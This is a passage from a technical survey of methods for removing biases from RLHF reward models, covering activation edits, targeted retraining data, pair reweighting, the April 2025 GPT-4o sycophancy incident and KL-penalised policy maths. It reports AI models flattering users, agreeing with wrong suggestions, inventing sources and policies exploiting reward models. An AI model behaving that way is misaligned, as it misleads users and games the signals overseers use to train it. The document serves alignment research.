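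The edit also reduced the penalty for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Removing a hedging probe brought the penalty to within four points of zero in every model. But it also weakened an appropriate preference for direct answers. When the recent models could identify the right answer, they had scored the direct version above the hedged one at least 84% of the time, but after the edit they did so only 55% to 77% of the time. When they couldn't identify the right answer, the share fell further, to between 13% and 61%, so the edited scores favoured directness more when the model was right.

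Removing the hedging probe also compressed the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, although accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Smaller scores act like a stronger KL penalty, so a policy trained on the edited reward with the old KL coefficient β would learn much less from it.

Results for position bias, a preference for options in a certain place in a list, varied by model. On multiple-choice maths, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's spread went from 7.6 to 7.7.

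### Choosing the strength

Fein and colleagues used full strength for all of these edits and varied it only for stated confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that choice correlated with whether the model could pick the correct answer from the alternatives. The correlation would be high for a well-calibrated reward model, which would favour high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on the rest.

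| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the edit doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds in Skywork-Llama-8B. The researchers suggest that in a strongly biased model the probe captures a blanket preference for confident claims, which the edit can safely remove, while in a better-calibrated model the same directions also carry information about whether the answer is right. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation nearly disappeared in both models.

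No single edit strength suits every model, and designers can't determine the right one from the probe. To choose it, they need answers they already know to be right or wrong, so the edit requires some labelled data even though it doesn't require retraining.

### Why agreement with the user resisted removal

Reward models also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agreed and disagreed with a user's suggestion, and removed it.

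On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the edit cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would have got wrong by itself, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI's model got worse on both measures in maths, where its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers tested five models on four datasets, and none of the 20 combinations improved on both measures. In 17 of them, the edit reduced agreement with both wrong and correct suggestions.

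The probe records whether an answer matches the user's suggestion, and the match looks much the same whether the user is right or wrong. To remove agreement with wrong suggestions but keep agreement with right ones, the edit would have to depend on the correct answer, which the probe doesn't capture.

A separate test supports this explanation. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of answers apart by their activations, removed the direction it used, and retrained it. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. For wordy and concise answers, the classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at first and between 0.51 and 0.77 after they removed one direction. For right and wrong agreement, it scored only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal.

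Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are "low-complexity" biases, which a linear edit can largely remove, and that agreement is a "high-complexity" one. However, they tested length and agreement differently. The length test separated answers that had the feature from answers that lacked it, while the agreement test separated good and bad instances of the same feature. Agreement itself may be as easy to locate as length. The success of an edit seems to depend more on whether the designers want the reward to ignore the feature everywhere. Length shouldn't affect the choice between two equally correct answers, but agreement is right when the user is right. Stated confidence is also appropriate only some of the time, which fits its mixed results.

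The researchers also classed a preference for particular writing styles as resistant. All five reward models tended to favour text typical of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence that this bias is resistant is weaker, because removing one direction reduced the style classifier's accuracy to near chance in four of the five models.

### Editing features and neurons

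If one direction mixes several things, designers can try to edit smaller parts. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 131,072 features per layer, of which about 34 to 50 are active for a typical answer. They wrote 500 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same words, but only one had headings, bold text and other Markdown formatting. They picked the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with the formatting. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero and converts the rest back into ordinary activations.

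Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons, the units that each output a single number. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons most strongly correlated with each feature and fixes their outputs at the median values from 500 validation examples. This is meant to estimate what an answer would have scored if all answers had matched on those features. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in a reward model called GRM and 0.085% in another called FsfairX.

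Both papers used RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. The right answer has the fancier formatting on the easy level, and the wrong answer has it on the hard level. On the normal level, both answers have the same formatting.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six reward models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |
| SteerRM on Tulu, with features found in Skywork | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 |
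| CIRM on GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| CIRM on FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| Length penalty on FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 |

A reward model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three levels. SteerRM reduced the average gap between easy and hard from 42 points to 30, so more than two-thirds of it remained. The score on the normal level, where formatting can't help or hurt, fell by about one point. The score on the easy level fell mostly because the model got less undeserved help from formatting.

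The second row of the table shows the risk of reusing one model's edit in another. Tulu and Skywork are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but switching off Skywork's formatting features in Tulu lowered accuracy on the normal level by ten points. Tulu evidently relied on those features for something useful. Switching off features chosen for Tulu itself lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% across the six models, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that an edit needs sparse features to work, but Fein and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Fein and colleagues also started from a difference of averages, but they used projection, which removes only as much as each answer contains, and accuracy barely changed. Sun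 and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every answer, even plain ones with no formatting to remove, so their experiment rules out only this cruder edit.

CIRM had smaller side effects, but it also corrected much less bias. On pairs in the original RewardBench where the better answer was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. CIRM made both reward models slightly worse on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though paragraph count was one of the biases it was meant to correct. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edits for different biases may interfere with one another.

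### Whether other answers keep their scores

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, propose a reward model that designers can edit one feature at a time. Their model, SARM, computes its score directly from sparse features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

GPT-4o names each feature after reading the texts that activate it, and designers can then change that feature's weight. Zhang and colleagues say that changing the weight has no effect on answers where the feature is inactive.

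In SARM, changing a feature's weight by d changes an answer's score by d times the feature's activity, so the score stays the same if the feature is inactive. The answer's rank can still change, because competing answers may contain the feature. The other edits don't guarantee that scores stay the same for answers without the feature. Almost every answer has some component along a probe, so editing along it can change almost any score, and CIRM overrides its chosen neurons for every answer. In SteerRM, converting a single layer's activations into features and back moved scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with no feature switched off.

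The experimental evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety and compared scores on RewardBench 2 before and after. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores stayed "largely unchanged". They show this in charts but don't measure the change. The other scores also include both bad answers to safety questions and every answer on other subjects, so a change in the bad answers could be hard to see.

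The guarantee also covers only the feature, and a feature may not match its label. One that GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations" responds to advice about not asking for sensitive information by email, but also to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If it were half as active on the sign-off as on the advice, every extra point for the advice would add half a point for the sign-off, whatever weight the feature was given. A designer who wanted more ethical answers would then also be rewarding polite endings. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", responds to a joke about tourists in a bar and to advice on living frugally under an alias.

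SteerRM has the same problem. One of its formatting features responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, but GPT-4o-mini described it as "terms related to software installation and usage instructions". Switching the feature off may therefore affect how the reward model scores software instructions as well as how it treats headings. Separating the two concepts would require a feature that responds to only one of them, and the dictionary may not have one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not match the concepts people care about.

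SARM also requires building a new reward model, by discarding the upper half of a language model, attaching the sparse features and training the result on preference data. This didn't seem to hurt accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model from Skywork. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains a new, small reward model on sparse features, so the method is an alternative to editing an existing one.

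### Policies trained on an edited reward

Of the four edits, only CIRM has been tested by training policies on the edited model's judgements. Fein and colleagues chose the best of 64 existing answers, and the SteerRM and SARM papers tested only the reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the probe edit, also by selecting among existing answers, but the policies they trained used an ordinary length penalty instead.

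Shinoda and colleagues used edited and unedited reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest and trained policies on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning. The table shows the policies' results with labels from the unedited models first, then from the edited ones. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

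| Policy and reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama 3 with FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma 2 with GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma 2 with FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

Most of the results improved, but it isn't clear that less bias was the reason. The edited FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63.4% of pairs, up from 63.2% before the edit, and it favoured bold text slightly more. The policies trained on its labels improved anyway. With GRM, the edit reduced the bias in the labels but barely changed Gemma 2's behaviour. Gemma 2's answers were 16% longer than before training when it was trained on the unedited labels, and 14% longer with the edited ones. With the length penalty they were 10% shorter,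 which suggests that the penalty overcorrected.

The experiment also can't show whether compressed scores would cause trouble in reinforcement learning. Shinoda and colleagues used the scores only to choose the best and worst of five answers, so shrinking all the gaps between scores proportionally would have produced the same training data.

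## Whether new data has fewer side effects

Most edits to a reward model's internals also changed scores that their designers wanted to keep. Retraining on better data avoids the need to find a direction in the activations and choose how much of it to remove, because the reward model learns what to ignore from which answers win. There is good evidence that this can work, but data repairs also overshoot, and their side effects can be harder to foresee than those of edits.

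### Training against five biases

The best evidence that new data has fewer side effects comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies five features of language models' writing: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite the answers to add the feature. Any rewrite also changes other things, such as a clumsy phrase, so comparing it with the original would mix the effect of the jargon with the effect of being rewritten. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the jargon-filled version a second time to take the jargon out, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. (For vagueness, the three were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed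 expertise.)

The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the public Skywork preference dataset. On average, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs. The mismatch was largest for jargon and vagueness, where it exceeded half of pairs. People chose the version with jargon in 21% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47%. Lists needed little correction, since people and reward models both favoured them about nine times out of ten.

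Bharadwaj and colleagues built the new training data from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and left the chosen one unchanged. Nobody had to judge the new pairs, because the rejected answer was already the worse one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each bias, and for lists and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, barely changed.

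The average hides large differences between the biases. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
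| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The reward models' disagreement with people rose slightly on sycophancy and structure, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, but the new data still reduced both preferences.

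The way the pairs were built makes this likely. The feature appears only in losing answers, so every pair lowers its value. In the worked example at the start, opposite kinds of comparison held the length weight at zero. Here the loss keeps falling as the weight becomes more negative, so the correction continues until training stops. Designers therefore have to tune the number of pairs and the length of training, just as they tune the strength of a probe edit. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models chose jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate. The same recipe was too weak for length, since the models still chose the longer answer in 45% of pairs, against 34% for people, and it was too strong for lists.

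### Letting a model look for the faults

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to discover features from the reward model's scores. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe in a sentence what the higher-scoring one does that the reward model might be rewarding, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

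A plausible description may still be wrong, so each one is tested. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. The description passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. Descriptions that pass are used as preferred examples to train the explainer further. After this training, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed for the reward model FsfairX, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

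To look for biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a description if it passed the test and the reward model had preferred the answer that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. For a reward model called RM-Mistral, this left six suspected faults:

- padding an answer with repetition
- polished or prestigious wording
- restating the user's own details
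- adding neighbouring topics nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o added these faults to rejected answers, and a second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better. This left 528 to 811 pairs for each reward model, and the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy. The off-topic and sycophancy columns show two of RewardHackBench's categories.

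| Reward model and extra data | RewardHackBench | Off-topic | Sycophancy | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 70.2 | 53.5 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary | 74.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, targeted | 77.8 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral, none | 70.2 | 47.4 | 77.6 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral, ordinary | 76.2 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
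| RM-Mistral, targeted | 78.7 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B, none | 76.9 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B, ordinary | 77.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B, targeted | 78.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted mix gave the best overall result on both tests of superficial tricks, with little loss of general accuracy. But ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they account for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork's model, which started the strongest, gained about a point on each test.

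The method automates the search for faults, but people and models still decide what counts as one. A human label applies to the whole answer, so a reward model may have picked the wrong answer for one reason while the explainer describes another, harmless one. GPT-5.5 then has to judge which descriptions have nothing to do with quality. The last item on RM-Mistral's list, a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, is debatable. Fein and colleagues treated a bias against hedging as a fault and removed it with a probe, whereas He and colleagues treat the preference for precise uncertainty as a possible trick for appearing credible. Both could be right about their own examples, but a developer who applied both corrections would push the reward for expressed doubt in opposite directions.

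### Reweighting the pairs already in the dataset

Designers can also change what a reward model learns from a dataset by weighting some pairs more than others, without writing or collecting new ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this with 74,508 Skywork pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They targeted the gap between the easy level of RM-Bench, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and the hard level, where the wrong answer does.

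The researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and measured each copy's loss on every training pair and on each level of the test. If the copies that fit a certain pair well also tend to do well on the hard level, giving that pair more weight should improve results on that level. The researchers used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, aiming to improve the hard level at the expense of the easy one, and retrained the model from the start. About 5% of pairs got a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

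Accuracy on the hard level rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed. But in one category, harmless requests that the system should answer, accuracy on the easy level fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model scored a refusal above a proper answer almost half the time.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal because it was helpful. The style correction reduced the weight of these pairs along with those in which long answers had won because of their length, and the reward model lost much of what it had learned about needless refusals. The researchers could find the cause because each weight belongs to a pair they could read, which is an advantage over most retraining. But they found it only after the damage appeared in a test that happened to include harmless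 requests.

They then set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, including requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer, at each of the three levels. The table compares both versions with the best main result for SteerRM, which switches off formatting features inside the reward model. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
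|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Reweighting with 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM on Tulu | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | not reported |

The finer targets reduced the losses on RM-Bench but tripled the loss on RewardBench 2, which has different prompts. The RM-Bench result is almost identical to SteerRM's. The comparison is rough, since the two methods corrected different reward models and the reweighting used RM-Bench both to set its targets and to measure its success. Still, it provides no evidence that changing the data has fewer side effects than changing the activations.

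### Curated data that reversed a bias

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove length bias by curating much more data. According to Wang and colleagues, the Skywork V2 developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and the resulting models are among the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

Three of these models were among the five that Fein and colleagues tested on school maths. All three had acquired the opposite bias, as had AllenAI's model, which was also trained on data curated against verbosity. The wrong answers in that test averaged 184 words and the concise right answers 171. When a language model padded the right answers to an average of 477 words, these reward models more often preferred the wrong ones. They were favouring brevity over correctness, whereas a reader could fairly mark down a tedious, padded answer against a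 concise right one.

Some of this effect may come from other changes that the padding introduced, because Fein and colleagues rewrote each answer only once. No one has isolated the cause by training the same reward model on curated and uncurated versions of the data. But curation could plausibly produce the effect. Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and curators discard 300 of those wins because the extra length was only padding. The shorter answer now wins 400 of the remaining 700, or 57%. Even if every deletion was correct, a reward model trained on the remaining data would learn that shorter answers tend to be better.

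### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known side effect of new feedback appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model. According to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

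Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but small side effects can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point higher than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.6. Training still favours honesty after either change alone, because the honest reply remains 0.4 ahead. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 and training favours flattery.

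The tests before launch gave little warning. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Such comparisons rely partly on thumbs ratings, so users' taste for agreeable replies would have improved the test result as well as the reward. None of the evaluations that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

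The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI quickly reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step repaired the reward. For later versions, the company planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

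This case mixes new data with something closer to a direct edit, since users supplied the ratings but developers decided to add them to the reward and how much they should count. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case still shows that genuine feedback from very many people can make a reward worse, even when most of the ratings are informative.

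More careful labelling might not have solved the problem. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, so their labels would do little to train a reward model against flattery. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so cheaper labels from AI would have been worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) places the root cause in the preference data but argues that removing human bias at the source is often infeasible. It recommends editing the reward directly by adding a penalty for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to stop training from making the policy agree with them more than it did before training. This requires a reliable detector of agreement and someone who knows which claims are false.

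### Proportions that nobody chose

A designer who writes a penalty decides what it applies to and how large it is. Someone who assembles a dataset decides about one pair of responses at a time, but the reward model also learns from patterns across the whole dataset, namely how often responses with each feature are preferred and which other features appear with it. No one chooses these patterns, and they often go unchecked.

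Jargon is a good example. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned only this fact would give jargon a bonus of log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points. With β at 0.25, the exact solution given earlier shows that this bonus doubles the odds that the policy uses jargon. Yet when people saw pairs that differed mainly in jargon, they chose the answer with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.33 points. Jargon probably won in the dataset because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it, not because annotators preferred it.

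The refusals that OpenAI traced to 1% of its data arose in a similar way, from a proportion that the labelling instructions did not specify. Relabelling or rebalancing a dataset is therefore also an edit, but it is much harder to inspect. Anyone can see a bonus of 0.18 for jargon and object to it, but to find the same bonus in 80,000 comparisons, they would first have to think of counting jargon.

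Data built to correct known faults can also introduce unintended preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added about 15,000 pairs to the training data of a reward model for clinical counselling. The rejected reply in each pair showed at least one habit that an earlier policy had exploited, such as asking several questions at once. The preferred reply had none of these habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The score requirement was meant to ensure quality, but it may also have passed the old model's remaining preferences on to the new one. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits.

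The same lack of control gives data its main advantage, the ability to correct faults nobody has described. In He and colleagues' control runs, about 1,500 ordinary pairs, which the researchers hadn't chosen to change either score, raised RM-Mistral's score on off-topic answers from 47.4 to 69.5 but lowered its score on sycophancy from 77.6 to 72.4. The other two reward models also improved on off-topic answers and got worse on sycophancy. The losses were only a few points.

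The reweighting experiment allows a more direct comparison between correcting a diagnosed fault and correcting an undiagnosed one. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on the difference in length between the two answers, as a designer might after diagnosing length bias. These weights overshot so far that the reward model did better on the hard level than on the easy one, and they reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than the weights calculated from test results did. The test-based weights worked far better, though they correlated only weakly with length (about −0.23). They must have reflected other differences between the pairs, which the researchers could correct for without knowing what they were.

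## Whether a local change in reward stays local in behaviour

Most of those side effects were unwanted changes in a reward model's scores. But even a correction that changes only one answer's score affects how often the policy gives every other answer to the same prompt. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a policy that gives one answer less often must give others more often. Designers who penalise a bad answer therefore need to know what will replace it.

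### The best policy under a drift penalty

The exact solution for training with a KL penalty, which the earlier examples used without proof, shows where the probability goes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few steps. For a single prompt, training maximises the average over the policy's answers of:

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of:

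log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β = log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 across all the answers, so we call their sum Z and divide each term by it. This gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π*, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published in 2005 and 2007.

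Now suppose that a policy is already the best one for the reward r, and the designers add a correction term g. The new best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β) × exp(g/β), and the first two factors are the old policy up to a constant. Therefore:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(g/β)

In this ideal case, a local change in reward has predictable and fairly local effects. If a correction changes the scores of some answers to a prompt, the probabilities of the other answers to that prompt all change by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Each prompt has its own normalising constant Z, so the correction doesn't affect answers to other prompts.

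### Where the probability goes

Suppose a chatbot asked for a source cites an invented article 60% of the time, an invented book 10% of the time and a real article 30% of the time. The designers notice the invented articles and subtract 3β from those articles' score. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the weight on invented articles falls from 60 to 3, while the other weights stay at 10 and 30. Dividing by the new total of 43 gives 7% invented articles, 23% invented books and 70% real articles. The table compares this with other corrections.

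| Correction | Invented article | Invented book | Real article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Penalty of 3β on invented articles | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| Constraint capping invented articles at 5% | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Hard override that forbids invented articles | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Feedback that lowers both kinds of invention by 3β | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Feedback that lowers all articles by 3β | 21% | 69% | 10% |

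The penalty reduces the share of invented sources from 70% to 30%, but invented books more than double, even though their score didn't change. A stronger penalty wouldn't fix this, because even a complete ban on invented articles leaves invented books at 25%. The ban works as well as it does only because real articles were the most common alternative. If the policy had cited invented books 39% of the time and real articles 1%, banning invented articles would have raised invented books to 97.5%. These figures don't include any further adaptation by the policy, which occurs in experiments with successive patches.

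New feedback can work better than a direct penalty on invented articles if the reward model learns from it to penalise invented sources in general. If a judge marks down invented articles and the model also lowers its score for invented books, 90% of answers cite a real source. Invented articles are slightly more common than under the direct penalty (9% against 7%), because fewer answers switch to invented books.

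The same tendency to generalise can also cause errors. If judges see many invented articles and few real ones, the reward model may learn to lower the score of all cited articles, including real ones. The policy then cites an invented book 69% of the time. The direct penalty doesn't lower the score of real articles if it identifies invented ones correctly.

### Constraints that set their own penalty

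In the table, the penalty of 3β and the cap of 5% have almost the same effect, but the choice between them matters when designers don't know how common the failure is. If the policy had started with 90% invented articles, the penalty would have reduced them to 31% and the cap to 5%.

Training under a constraint adjusts a penalty until the failure is rare enough. The designers choose a cost c for each answer and a ceiling on the average cost. Training then uses the reward r − λc, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual method, which raises λ while the average cost is above the ceiling and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average cost is below.

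For the invented sources, let c be 1 for an invented article and 0 for anything else, with a ceiling of 0.05. Setting λ to 2β leaves invented articles at 17%, 4β brings them down to 2.7%, and 3.35β meets the ceiling exactly. Lower ceilings need larger penalties: 5β for 1% and 7.3β for 0.1%. No finite penalty reaches zero, so a hard override is equivalent to an infinite penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave badly ended stories a fixed score of −1, which made such endings rarer but couldn't rule them out because it was finite. To rule out an answer completely, designers have to block it outside the reward, for example with a filter that discards it and samples another from the policy.

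*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier method to language models. Crowdworkers at first found it hard to weigh helpfulness against harm, so the researchers asked them to judge each separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost was positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. During training, λ rose and fell with the policy's average cost.

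They also tried seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's comparisons. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Each round included new preference data, and the last two included prompts people had written to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

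A more recent version finds λ before the system is used and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that raising λ never raises the best policy's average harmfulness score, c, so they can find the right value by binary search on a small set of prompts. The system then generates several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. They describe λ as a "shadow price" for harmfulness, meaning the weight on c at which the best policy stays within the safety limit. This value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to find it.

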